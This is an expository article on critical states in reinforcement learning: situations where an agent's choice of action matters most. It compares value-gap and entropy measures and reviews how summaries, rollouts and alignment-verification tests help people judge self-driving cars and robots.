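# Critical states as summaries of an agent's behavior

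## Why people are shown only some of an agent's decisions

A critical state is a situation in which an agent's choice of action greatly affects the outcome. An agent here means a robot, self-driving car or game-playing program that acts by a rule it has learned. People who ride in such a car or supervise such a robot have good reason to want to know how it will act, but the rule is usually encoded in a neural network, where nobody can read it line by line. One remedy is to summarize the agent's behavior by showing people images or short clips of what it does in only a handful of critical states.

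The case for showing people only a few of an agent's decisions rests on the claim that the choice of action matters a great deal in a few states but hardly at all in most.

### A car on a highway

*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the claim with a self-driving car on a highway. When no other vehicle is nearby, it makes little difference whether the car holds its speed or slightly slows or drifts to one side. But if the vehicle directly ahead brakes hard, the car has to slow down at once.

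Researchers measure "how much it matters" using ideas from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. Its standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent is in a state $s$ (for a car, its lane, speed and distance to other cars) and takes an action $a$. It then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ and receives a reward $R(s,a,s')$, a number that might be positive for forward progress and strongly negative for a collision. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there.

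The policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the rule by which the agent chooses: a probability for each action in each state. The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time, and a discount factor $\gamma$, greater than 0 and at most 1, makes later rewards count for less:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 60 percent of the same reward now.

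The action value, or Q-value, is the total future reward (discounted in this way) that the agent can expect if it takes a given action now and follows its policy from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\Big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a' \mid s')\,Q^\pi(s',a')\Big]$$

In words: the reward for this step, plus the discounted value of wherever the step leads. (Huang and colleagues write the formula with the best next action in place of the policy's average over next actions. The two versions agree when the policy always takes the action with the highest value.)

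As an example with invented numbers, suppose each step lasts one second. The car earns 1 per step at its target speed, 0.9 slightly off it, 0 for braking hard, and −100 for a collision, which ends the drive. Driving at the target speed forever is then worth $1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2 + \dots = 20$. Suppose also that the road is clear after this one second, unless the car has crashed.

| Action now | Value on an empty road | Value close behind a braking vehicle |
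|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 20.0 | −100 |
| Slow slightly | 19.9 | −100 |
| Speed up slightly | 19.9 | −100 |
| Brake hard | 19.0 | 19.0 |

The values of the best and worst actions differ by 1 on the empty road and by 119 behind the braking vehicle. Such a difference between the action values in one state is a value gap, and a critical state has a large one.

An action's value depends on the policy the car follows from then on, as well as on the road. Suppose the vehicle ahead starts braking while the car still has a second to spare. Under a policy that will brake in the next second, holding speed for now is worth $1 + 0.95 \times 19 = 19.05$, about the same as braking at once, so the state is not critical even though the danger is visible. Under a policy that never brakes, holding speed is worth $1 + 0.95 \times (-100) = -94$, and the gap between the two actions is enormous.

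### Why a good record is not enough

People usually get a statistic about an agent instead of seeing its decisions. A passenger might hear that a car has driven more than a million miles without causing an accident, but Huang and colleagues point out that she still has no way of knowing which states the car cannot handle.

A single success rate can hide large differences between robot policies. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven policies that control a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions. Two of them, GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA, each completed 95.00 percent of the tasks under normal conditions. The study then disturbed the conditions in 22 ways, from blurred images to delayed commands, and success fell to 57.38 percent for GR00T-N1.7 and 49.67 percent for AVA-VLA. Even those figures hide a much wider gap when the instruction contained distracting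 text. At the mildest setting, AVA-VLA kept 1.6 percent of its normal success, while GR00T-N1.7 and four other policies kept roughly 60 to 73 percent of theirs.

Averaging over harder conditions doesn't help much. Two further policies in the same test, CogACT and TBD-VLA, kept almost identical shares of their normal success overall (62.06 and 62.30 percent). But when the testers withheld the robot's readings of its own position, CogACT kept 70.9 percent and TBD-VLA only 37.7. An earlier benchmark, *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), reports success falling from 95 percent to below 30 under modest changes to conditions such as the camera angle. It also found that the policies tended to ignore their instructions altogether, which a reader couldn't infer from the 95 percent success rate.

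The same thing happens outside the laboratory. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, quotes the safety chief of Waymo, the self-driving taxi company, as saying its cars safely navigate thousands of school-bus encounters every week. But the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses. Both statements can be true, because a few dozen failures among many thousands of encounters leave the success rate high, but parents still need to know about those failures. The Straits Times, in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), reported that the US road-safety regulator had opened a query into 2,895 of the cars because most of the violations came after Waymo said it had completed a software fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026.

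One approach is to report failures by type. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends that evaluators describe the failures they see and how often they occur, with pictures or video. In its example, which compares six policies trained on the same data, policy 5 missed the bowl it was reaching for nine times, while policies 1, 2 and 3 never did. Such a report is better than a percentage alone, but it covers only failures that occurred during the test.

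Serious mistakes may not show up even when someone watches an agent for a long time. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) named the difficulty of learning from dangerous events when they are so rare. Their 2022 preprint estimates that a self-driving car as safe as a human driver would cover about 100 million miles for each fatal crash. By that figure, such a car would have about a 99% chance of driving a million miles without a fatal crash, and a car ten times as dangerous would still have about a 90% chance. A million miles without a fatal crash would therefore barely help a passenger tell the two cars apart.

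### Long recordings and the summary budget

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, give two reasons not to show people everything an agent does. Much of it is of no interest to a viewer (their example is a car stuck in traffic for an hour), and people who face a long recording may give up early or stop paying attention, and so miss the states that matter. The problem is worse when those states are rare. Liu and Feng use one in a million as an example of how small the share of informative events can be. At one state per second, a viewer would have to watch eleven and a half days of driving, on average, to see one. They add that informative events include near misses as well as crashes, so showing only the crashes would not be enough.

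There are too many possible states to show people what the agent does in each one. *Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019) notes that a self-driving car's states combine speed, weather, road conditions, distances and a stream of sensor data, and that even an experienced driver will never have met or imagined many of them.

Amir and Amir define summarizing an agent's behavior as choosing a set of clips $T = \langle t_1, \dots, t_k \rangle$ from recordings of the agent, where each clip covers $l$ consecutive states and the actions taken in them. The number of clips, $k$, is the summary's budget, and it represents the time and effort a viewer can be expected to give. Their experiments used $k = 5$ and $l = 40$. They use clips because a single moment without context may mean little. For example, in one of the Austin school-bus incidents, the car stopped briefly and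 then drove on while a student was crossing, and a still image of the stop would have looked fine.

Amir and colleagues also describe an alternative to finding the best set of size $k$, which is to find the smallest set that meets some guarantee, such as covering the different regions of the state space. With a fixed budget, every clip takes the place of another, so the summary depends almost entirely on the rule for choosing clips. A random choice mostly shows ordinary driving, because most driving is ordinary.

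### Two papers from 2018

Two groups turned the idea of critical states into summaries in the same year. Sandy Huang, Kush Bhatia, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted people to trust a robot only where it acts acceptably. They computed which states a policy treats as critical and showed people what it does there. Dan Amir and Ofra Amir, in Israel, built HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that selects clips from an agent's simulated runs around the states with the largest value gaps. Both groups calculated the gaps from the agent's own action values, though they measured them slightly differently. This way, nobody has to list the important situations by hand, but if an agent has learned its task poorly, its mistaken values also affect which states people see.

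*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by what they explain (a whole policy, a sequence of events or a single action) and by how they explain it. Among the works that explain whole policies, 29 produce policy summaries, the category that includes work on critical states. The largest group, with 88 works, replaces the neural network with something readable, such as a decision tree, or learns a readable policy from the start. Another 49 make the task's states, rewards or dynamics readable, and 10 offer tools for visual analysis.

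Among those 29, Saulières files HIGHLIGHTS under "sequences" (13 works) and Huang and colleagues under "critical states" (8 works). The categories are based on what the viewer sees, so two papers with nearly the same selection rule fall into different ones. Saulières also uses "critical states" more loosely than the definition above, including methods that pick out the states with the most influence on an agent's training and one that finds milestones on the way to a goal.

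### Four things a viewer may have to judge

"Understanding the agent" can mean several things, and studies of summaries have asked people for different ones. Four matter here:

1. Whether to deploy the agent at all. Would you get into this car?
2. When to take over. You are in the car, the vehicle ahead is braking, and you must decide whether to grab the wheel.
3. Which of two agents is better. Two cars are on offer and you can have one.
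4. What the agent is trying to achieve. Does the car brake to avoid a collision, or does it just dislike being close to other cars?

A person can get one of these right and another wrong. Someone may pick the better of two cars when neither is fit for the road, or know a car's objective exactly and not know that it fails in the rain. Deciding whether to deploy a car is also different from knowing when to take over from it, as an example from Huang and colleagues shows. A car's policy treats red lights and crosswalks as critical, including empty crosswalks, but not a pedestrian who crosses where there is no crosswalk. Two people can learn much the same thing about this policy and make opposite decisions about deploying it. One sees the empty crosswalk in the summary and declines to ride, while the other accepts the car and plans to watch for pedestrians in the open road.

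The experiments show a similar gap between people's choices and their reported trust or confidence. In the driving study by Huang and colleagues, people who had seen critical states chose to take over from the worse policy significantly more often than from the better one. Their trust ratings differed in the expected direction, but not significantly. In one comparison by Amir and Amir, summaries helped people pick the better agent but made them no more confident than random clips did. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers don't know what a short summary leaves out, so they feel they have seen enough with either kind.

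The best summary may depend on what it is used for. Amir and colleagues propose separate tests for predicting an agent's actions, inferring its rewards, judging its performance and working alongside it. They expect the best states to show to vary too. For example, an operator looking for a search-and-rescue robot's blind spots may most need to see the states where a mistake would have the worst consequences, while a buyer choosing between two robots may most need to see the states where they act differently.

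## How to measure whether the choice of action matters

Amir and Amir took their measure of a state's importance from research on teaching. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, studied a program that has mastered a game and coaches another program that is only starting to learn it. The teacher watches the student play and may tell it which action to take, but only a fixed number of times, so the timing of the advice matters. Torrey and Taylor's idea was that games have calm moments, when any move will do, and tense ones, when one move can win or lose the game. The teacher should save its advice for the tense ones, which it can find from its own action values:

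$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

If every action in a state has the same value, $I(s)$ is zero and advice would not help. The teacher gives advice when $I(s)$ reaches a chosen threshold.

Torrey and Taylor credit the formula to Clouse, who used it to estimate how confident a learner was in a given state. The result can indicate either the learner's confidence or how much the choice of action matters, depending on whose action values are used. If an expert rates all its actions about equally, the choice probably doesn't matter, but a beginner that does so may not have learned the difference yet. Torrey and Taylor used the teacher's fully learned values, whereas a summary uses those of the agent being summarized, which may be a beginner.

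They also saw that a teacher wastes advice in an important state if the student was about to choose the right action anyway. So they tested a version in which the student announces its move first and the teacher corrects only mistakes. Similarly, a large gap tells the viewer of a summary that a mistake in that state would matter a lot, but the viewer still has to judge whether the agent is making one.

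### Four measures

Best minus worst, the formula above, is the measure in HIGHLIGHTS. Huang and colleagues compare the best action with the average of all of them:

$$\max_a Q^\pi(s,a)-\bar{Q}^\pi(s)$$

Here $\bar{Q}^\pi(s)$ is the unweighted average of the action values in state $s$. The result is how much the agent would lose, on average, by picking an action uniformly at random instead of taking the best one.

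Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, adapted HIGHLIGHTS to agents that play Pac-Man with a deep neural network. Their measure, which Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, set out and reused, is best minus second best. With $a^*$ as the best action:

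$$Q^\pi(s,a^*)-\max_{a\neq a^*}Q^\pi(s,a)$$

Huang and colleagues also offer a measure that needs no action values, only the policy's probabilities. It is the entropy of the policy in a state:

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s))=-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\ln \pi(a\mid s)$$

Entropy is zero if the policy always takes the same action in a state and highest if it takes all actions equally often. With four actions, the maximum is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39 nats (the unit for entropy computed with natural logarithms). A state counts as critical when the policy's entropy there is below a threshold, because the policy then strongly prefers a few actions.

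The measures can disagree about very simple cases. The table shows three states with four actions each and invented action values. Entropy is computed from probabilities, so the values are converted with the softmax, a common rule that makes each action's probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}$. The temperature $\tau$ sets how random the choice is, and here it is 1.

| State | Action values | Best minus worst | Best minus average | Best minus second best | Entropy (nats) |
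|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 9, 9, 0 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0.98 |
| B | 6, 0, 0, 0 | 6 | 4.5 | 6 | 0.05 |
| C | 8, 8, 0, 0 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0.70 |

Best minus worst ranks the states A, C, B. State A comes first because it has one terrible action, even though its other three are almost equally good. Watching the agent there shows that it avoids the terrible action, which is useful to know but weak evidence of skill, because an agent choosing at random would avoid it three times out of four.

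Best minus average ranks them B, C, A. Only one of the four actions in state B is any good, and a random choice would pick it one time in four, so a viewer who sees the agent take it has better reason to think the agent is competent. But the worst mistake in B loses 6 points, while the worst mistake in A loses 10. If a summary based on best minus average had room for only one state, it would leave out A, where the agent could do the most damage.

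State C resembles a road with an obstacle directly ahead and a free lane on either side. The car must swerve, but left and right are equally good. The best action's value minus the second best's is zero, as it would be on an empty road where no action matters. A summary built on this measure would leave out the swerve. It would rank state B first by a wide margin, which suits a viewer who wants to see decisions with a single right answer.

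Ranking by entropy, lowest first, gives the order B, C, A, the same as ranking by best minus average. The two rankings' agreement depends on the temperature, as the effect of reward units will show.

### Absurd actions and duplicate actions

Best minus worst depends on the agent's single worst available action, which is often terrible. Suppose the car in the earlier example can also steer into the crash barrier, at a value of −100. The gap on the empty road rises from 1 to 120, just above the 119 behind the braking vehicle, so the empty road becomes the more critical state by this measure. Best minus average is still much larger behind the braking vehicle (about 95 against 24), and so is best minus second best (119 against 0.1).

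Amir and Amir acknowledge this weakness. They write that best minus worst may make no sense where many actions are possible, because the agent will never consider the worst one, and they suggest looking at the variance of the action values or at regret instead. Best minus average is less sensitive to one very bad action, because that action is only one of several being averaged, but it is still affected. If the worst action in state A were worth −90 instead of 0, best minus worst would rise from 10 to 100 and best minus average from 3 to 25.5, while best minus second best would stay at 1.

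For Pac-Man, Septon and colleagues used the value of the best action minus that of the second best, because the game accepts actions that the player never needs. There are nine actions: four directions, four diagonals and staying put. The maze has no diagonal corridors, so the game converts each diagonal into one of the ordinary directions. The agents often ignored these redundant actions and always gave them low values, so the worst action was of little interest. In a highway simulator with five actions (change lane left or right, speed up, slow down, do nothing), they kept best minus worst.

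Their reason for the change exposes a problem with the new measure. If a diagonal ends up as an ordinary move, one of the diagonals should often be exactly as good as the best move, so the gap between best and second best should often be zero. The measure picks out states in Pac-Man only because the agents have not learned what the diagonals are worth. Adding a redundant button to the controls can make a state look less critical even though the situation hasn't changed. If state B gains an exact copy of its best action, its values become 6, 6, 0, 0 and 0, and best minus second best falls from 6 to 0. Best minus average falls to 3.6, and best minus worst stays at 6.

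### The units of reward

Rewards have no natural unit. A designer might give a driving agent 1 point per second and −100 for a crash, or 10 points and −1,000. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every action value, and every gap between action values, by that number, but doesn't change which action is best in each state. A threshold of 5 on the gap between the best and worst action values could therefore mark a few of the first agent's states as critical and nearly all of the second's, even if the two agents drive identically.

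Torrey and Taylor trained agents on Mountain Car, a task in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The range of $I(s)$ differed between agents, but $I(s)$ rose and fell in the same pattern for every agent as the car rocked. $I(s)$ could therefore be used to compare the importance of states within one agent, but not to compare one agent with another.

It is therefore safer to rank each agent's states against one another and show the top few, as both groups did in 2018. But ranking gives every agent critical states, even one whose choices never matter much. A viewer who sees ten critical states from each of two cars can't tell whether the choices mattered about as much for one car as for the other.

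Changing the units does more harm to the entropy measure, because it can change the order of states within one agent. If the temperature stays at 1, multiplying the values in the table by ten has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 0.1. State A's entropy drops from 0.98 to 0.001, because its two best values now differ by 10 and the policy almost always chooses the best action. State C's entropy stays at 0.69 because its best values are still tied. The order becomes B, A, C, the same as for best minus second best. Dividing the values by ten gives entropies of 1.33 for A, 1.35 for B and 1.31 for C, which moves state B from most critical to least.

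### Steering wheels and other continuous controls

Some actions, such as steering, vary continuously. Huang and colleagues trained a car to choose any change in steering between −1 and 1, then divided that range evenly into 200 actions to compute value gaps. Entropy has a version for continuous actions, so it doesn't need this step.

For a steering angle divided into a grid of actions, the value of the best action minus that of the second best is a poor measure. Two neighboring angles usually have almost the same value, so the gap is close to zero everywhere and shrinks further as the grid gets finer. The best value minus the average is a better measure. If a tenth of the steering range leads to a crash that loses 100 points and the rest is equally good, this gap is about 10, whether the grid has 200 actions or 20,000. But it depends on where the range ends, so widening the range to include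 turns so sharp that they always cause a crash increases the gap in every state.

### Why the policy has to be trained to act randomly

A more basic problem with entropy is that many learned policies are deterministic, or close to it: they take the action with the highest value even if it is only slightly better than the others. Such a policy has zero or near-zero entropy both on the empty road and behind the braking vehicle, so every state looks critical.

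Huang and colleagues avoided this through maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for acting unpredictably. The agent maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\Big(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\Big)\right]$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much randomness is worth compared with ordinary reward. On an empty road the car gains by varying its steering, because variety earns the bonus and costs almost nothing. When a wrong turn would cause a crash, the bonus is too small to justify the risk, and the policy settles on the few actions that work. In theory the best policy under this objective chooses actions by a softmax with temperature $\alpha$ (over action values that include future bonuses).

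Even with this training, Huang and colleagues found action values more reliable than entropy for finding critical states. They explain that a policy may learn to collect the bonus by exploiting quirks of its environment, such as clipping, where the simulator treats any command beyond the limit as the limit itself. A car that has to turn as hard as possible can send many different commands beyond the limit, all with the same effect. The policy's entropy would be high even though the car makes the same turn each time, so the entropy measure would miss a state in which the car must turn hard.

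*CARL* (2025), a method for training language-model agents, does the opposite and treats states where the agent's choice of action has high entropy as the critical ones. It samples several actions in those states and only one in the others. This suits training, because if an agent always takes the same action in a state, the trainer has nothing to compare. But the two methods could label the same agent's states in opposite ways. Low entropy is a sign of high stakes only if training pushed the agent to act randomly where the choice made little difference, and in other agents it may just be a habit.

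### Subgoals, good positions and close decisions

A critical state is easy to confuse with a subgoal, a place the agent has to reach on the way to its goal. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu, 2022) explains policies by their subgoals, which it calls strategic states. The method groups states that the policy is likely to move between, then looks for states through which many of the policy's most likely paths leave the group. In a maze of four rooms, the groups are roughly the rooms and the strategic states are the doors.

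That selection of subgoals doesn't use action values, and a subgoal such as a door need not be critical. If the agent takes a wrong step in front of the door, it can step back and has lost two moves. With a discount factor of 0.95, a delay of two moves reduces the value of reaching the goal by about 10 percent. The gap between action values would be much larger at a ledge beside the path where one wrong step ends the game, though no route to the goal crosses the ledge. A viewer can use subgoals to see where the agent is heading and critical states to see where a mistake would do serious harm. Some states are both, such as a door that locks behind the agent.

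Luss and colleagues also distinguish strategic states from bottlenecks. Bottlenecks come from random walks through the environment and help an agent learn, so they are the same for every policy. Strategic states, like critical states, depend on the policy.

A state's value is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, and a state can have a high value without being critical. The car's best action is worth 20 on the empty road and 19 behind the braking vehicle, so the two states are about equally good, but only the second is critical. If a crash is certain whatever the car does, every action is worth −100 and the gap between actions is zero. Huang and colleagues mention that their simulated car often met such situations, because it could steer but not brake and all the other cars were slower. The critical state, if there was one, came earlier, while the car could still get out of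 the way. *Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that includes an overview of an agent's states by expected future reward. Such an overview would show that the car was in serious trouble, but not when it could still have avoided the crash.

Researchers who study how much data an agent needs also use gaps between action values, but they mostly worry about small gaps. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the action gap as the value of the best action minus the value of another action, both under the best possible policy. States where the actions are nearly tied are hard for a learner, because it takes many trials to tell a value of 10 from one of 9.9. These states are the least worrying for a passenger, who loses only 0.1 if the car picks the worse action.

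### Estimating action values by trying the actions

Three of the four measures need action values, which many agents don't have. Some learn only a policy, and others learn values for states but not for actions. Huang and colleagues point out that state values are enough if one can try each action for a single step. An action's value is then the reward for that step plus the discounted value of the state it leads to.

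With no learned values at all, the alternative is a rollout: put the agent in the state, make it take a given action, let it continue by its own policy, and add up the rewards. *What Makes a Good Move?* (2026) does this for agents that play visual games. It restores the same state before each candidate action, runs $K$ continuations of at most $H$ decisions under a frozen copy of the policy, and averages the gain in score:

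$$\widehat{Q}(s,a)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\text{final score in run }k-\text{score at }s\Big)$$

Whatever happens after $H$ decisions doesn't count, so a mistake with slow consequences may look harmless.

Chance differences between the runs also make gaps look bigger than they are. Suppose four actions have the same true value, but each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest estimate will exceed the lowest by about 8 points on average, and best minus average will be about 4. Both match the gaps in state C. Halving the error takes four times as many continuations, so a summary based on too few of them may include many states whose gaps are due only to chance.

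Rollouts also require an environment that can be rewound. *TreeIRL* (2025), a study of planning for urban driving, notes that they need a complete model of the environment or an estimate of one. Nobody can put a real car back behind the same braking vehicle to try a different action, so the gaps for a physical robot come from a simulator and can be no more accurate than the simulator.

Rollouts can require too much computation to be practical. *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026) studies agents that repair faults in a computer network. Each rollout requires rebuilding an emulated network, reintroducing the faults and replaying everything the agent did up to that point. Estimating the value of every action in only 30 runs would have taken 114,520 resumed episodes and an estimated 6,000 GPU-hours.

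Those rollouts also missed harmful actions. They scored each action by how much it changed the agent's chance of completing the repair, and they gave a score of zero to all 19 actions that a separate check had rated −2 or worse. According to the study, the outcome under this agent was already nearly settled by the time an action first moved the network closer to repair or further from it. If an agent will fail whatever it does next, it has no critical states by any measure of value gaps, however much damage its actions do.

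Some substitutes need less computation. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), a method for training software-engineering agents, has the agent take a different action at selected decisions and compares the result of that one new run with the original. A single pair of runs is weak evidence about any particular state, but it may be good enough for training, where errors can average out over many decisions. *ProAct* (2026) replaces the language model with a policy that acts at random after the state being evaluated. In the number puzzle 2048, this produced more than 1,000 continuations in under three seconds.

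However, a random continuation can change which states count as critical. The car with a second to spare behind a braking vehicle was not in a critical state as long as its policy would brake in time. If the continuation instead picks among the four actions at random, braking at once is worth about 13 and holding speed about −67. The state looks critical only because the random actions that follow may not brake the car in time.

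Random actions can also stand in for errors. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the "true criticality" of a moment as the reward an agent can expect to lose if it takes $n$ random actions in a row and then goes back to its policy. With $n=1$ and a policy that always takes the best action, this equals the value of the best action minus the average value of all the actions. Larger values of $n$ can identify moments when the agent could recover from one error but not from several. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how to estimate the loss by simulating the random actions repeatedly until the average loss is 95 percent likely to be within 0.2 of the true value.

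Since that is too slow to do while the agent is running, both papers use a faster proxy that tends to rise and fall with the true figure. They convert the proxy into a safety margin, which is the number of random actions the agent can take before the risk of losing more than a chosen amount becomes too high. A supervisor can interpret a margin of three actions more easily than a gap of 4.5 points, although someone still has to choose the acceptable loss in units of reward. For an agent playing the Atari game Beamrider, the 5 percent of moments with the smallest margins contained 47 percent of its losses. This result covers only one agent in one game, but it supports the idea that a small share of decisions can account for much of what goes wrong.

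## What a large value gap reveals about the agent's objective

A mistake in a state with a large value gap costs the agent a lot, so it is tempting to think that such a state is also the best place to find out what the agent is trying to achieve. Huang and colleagues come close to this when they write that a few critical states capture the "essence of the policy". But a policy is only what the agent does, and the objective is the reward it is pursuing. Getting from one to the other takes an argument with three steps:

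1. Where the value gap is large, a competent agent's choice of action is not arbitrary.
2. A choice that is not arbitrary reflects what the agent values.
3. So a viewer who sees the choice learns what the agent values.

It is reasonable to accept that the agent's choice is not arbitrary, at least for agents that have learned their action values well, and that the agent's objective explains the choice. But other objectives might explain it equally well. A car would brake behind a braking vehicle if its objective were to protect its passengers, to protect only its own paintwork, or only to arrive on time, because a crash would make it very late. A passenger who watches the car brake can't tell from that which objective it has.

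Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, looked for situations that distinguish cars that trade safety against efficiency in different proportions. On an empty highway, they all drive at the speed limit and stay in their lane. When merging next to another vehicle, an aggressive car speeds up and cuts in, while a defensive one brakes and merges behind. The merge is informative because the cars' objectives lead to different actions there. An emergency stop can be as uninformative as the empty highway, even though the stakes are much higher, because all the cars do the same thing.

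### Two objectives and two states

Inferring an objective from behavior is known as inverse reinforcement learning. A common assumption is that the agent usually picks better actions but sometimes errs, and that it errs less often when the error would cost more. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, write the probability of an action under a candidate objective $w$ as

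$$P(a\mid s,w)=\frac{\exp(\beta Q_w(s,a))}{\sum_b \exp(\beta Q_w(s,b))}$$

This is the softmax rule again, with $\beta$ as one over the temperature. An observer who has seen an action can compare two objectives by their likelihood ratio, the action's probability under one objective divided by its probability under the other. A ratio of 1 means the action is no evidence about which objective is the true one.

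Take $\beta=1$ and two candidate objectives, A and B, in two states with two actions each. The agent takes action 1 both times.

| State | Values of actions 1 and 2 under A | Values under B | Probability of action 1 under A | Probability under B | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 10, 0 | 10, 0 | 0.99995 | 0.99995 | 1 |
| Merge | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 2.7 |

An observer who starts out thinking A and B equally likely still thinks so after seeing the emergency, or a hundred like it. After seeing the agent take action 1 in one merge, she gives A a probability of 73 percent. If it takes action 1 in five such merges out of five, the likelihood ratio is $e^5$, or about 148, and she is more than 99 percent sure of A.

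However, because the gap in the merge is small, the agent takes action 2 about 27 percent of the time even if A is the true objective, and the observer then leans toward the wrong one. If the values were 10 and 0 under A but 0 and 10 under B, the ratio would be about 22,000, and one observation would be enough to tell the objectives apart. So a large gap strengthens the evidence where the objectives already lead to different actions, but it can't create that difference. A summary algorithm that calculates the gap from the agent's own action values can't determine whether a rival objective would lead to the same action.

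How much the size of the gap matters also depends on the observer. Huang, Held and colleagues describe an ideal observer who eliminates every objective under which the observed behavior is not perfectly optimal. She learns as much from a gap of 0.01 as from a gap of 100. They doubt that people reason this way, because people can't always distinguish optimal behavior from slightly worse behavior. In their alternative models, the observer either keeps an objective if its optimal behavior is close enough to what she saw, or considers it less likely the more its optimal behavior differs from what she saw. Such an observer would learn little from a choice between actions of nearly equal value.

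The table also doesn't show that the agent rates the state as critical, which viewers of a summary may learn. Suppose one car stops at an empty crosswalk because it expects a huge penalty for driving on, and another stops because stopping barely reduces its reward. Only the first car would have a large value gap there, so a viewer who knows that the clips show states with large gaps could tell the cars apart. But she would need to see the gaps on a common scale, not just a ranking.

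### Ruling out reward weights

*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) analyzes this problem geometrically. It aims to provide a kind of driver's test, a short list of questions that a person could ask any robot to check whether its behavior agrees with her values. The paper calls a robot exactly aligned if its policy is optimal under the tester's reward function, and approximately aligned, to within $\epsilon$, if its policy's value from every starting state is at most $\epsilon$ below that of the best possible policy.

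They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, $R(s)=w^\top\phi(s)$. The features $\phi(s)$ are known facts about a state, such as whether it is dry land or water, and the weights $w$ set how good or bad each one is. An action value is then a weighted sum too:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=w^\top\Phi^\pi(s,a)$$

where $\Phi^\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted total of each feature that the robot can expect after taking action $a$ and following its policy. If action $a$ is better than action $b$, the weights must satisfy

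$$w^\top\big(\Phi^\pi(s,a)-\Phi^\pi(s,b)\big)>0$$

This inequality restricts the weights to a half-space, ruling out all those on one side of a plane through the origin. Its left-hand side is the value gap between the two actions, but which weights it rules out depends only on the direction of the feature difference. Two choices with very different value gaps can therefore rule out exactly the same weights.

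In one of their test cases, a robot on an island receives a reward of 50 for reaching a green goal cell, −1 for each white cell of dry land and −50 for each blue cell of water. Suppose, in an invented layout, that ten cells along the shore each offer two equally long ways forward, one over a dry cell and one through a water cell. Ignoring discounting, choosing water lowers the return by 49 at each of them. All ten are highly critical, but they give the same inequality, that dry land is better than water.

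If the island also had a fork where one route to the goal crossed three dry cells and the other crossed four, taking the longer one would lose only 1 point. But taking the shorter one would show that the weight on dry land is negative, which no shoreline cell shows. A robot that gives dry land a weight of +1 would answer all ten shoreline questions correctly, then wander the island forever collecting points instead of going to the goal. A ten-state summary ranked by value gap would contain only shoreline cells and omit the fork.

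The half-spaces from all the states together enclose what Brown and colleagues call the aligned reward polytope. Any robot that acts optimally for weights inside it is aligned with the tester. The inequalities have to be strict to exclude a robot whose weights are all zero, since every behavior is optimal for such a robot, including behavior the tester would reject. Many of the half-spaces are redundant, and they can be found by removing each one in turn and using linear programming to check whether the others already imply it.

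### A test made of critical states

Some robots can only show what they would do in a given state. For these, Brown and colleagues built three tests, and a robot passes each of them if every action it gives is optimal by the tester's values:

- The critical-state test asks for the robot's action in every state where best minus average exceeds a threshold.
- The teaching-based test uses an algorithm called SCOT, which looks for the smallest set of trajectories (sequences of states and actions) that would teach the tester's reward function to a learner. The test hides the actions and asks the robot to fill them in.
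- The polytope-based test asks only about the states behind the non-redundant half-spaces.

The critical-state test uses the formula from Huang and colleagues, but with the tester's action values instead of the robot's. Brown and colleagues considered asking the robot for its own critical states and comparing them with the tester's. They rejected this because the tester's and robot's rewards may be in different units, so each would need a separately tuned threshold.

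A test that selects states using the tester's values covers states that matter to her even if the robot doesn't rate them as critical. A summary built from the robot's values would leave those out. But the test would never include an empty crosswalk that matters only to the robot. It also needs a tester who can write down her reward function and compute the best policy for it. A passenger can't do that, but she can watch clips that an algorithm has selected using the robot's values.

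### How the tests compared

On the island, two questions are enough to verify any robot that optimizes some weighting of the same features, provided it can compare whole trajectories. The questions are whether it would rather go to the goal than cross more dry land, and whether it would rather cross dry land than water. The polytope-based test needed the robot's actions in only two states. The teaching-based test used a trajectory that starts near the water and includes several redundant states, and the critical-state test included many redundant questions. A second map, with lava in place of the water and the same three rewards, also needed only two trajectory comparisons or two states.

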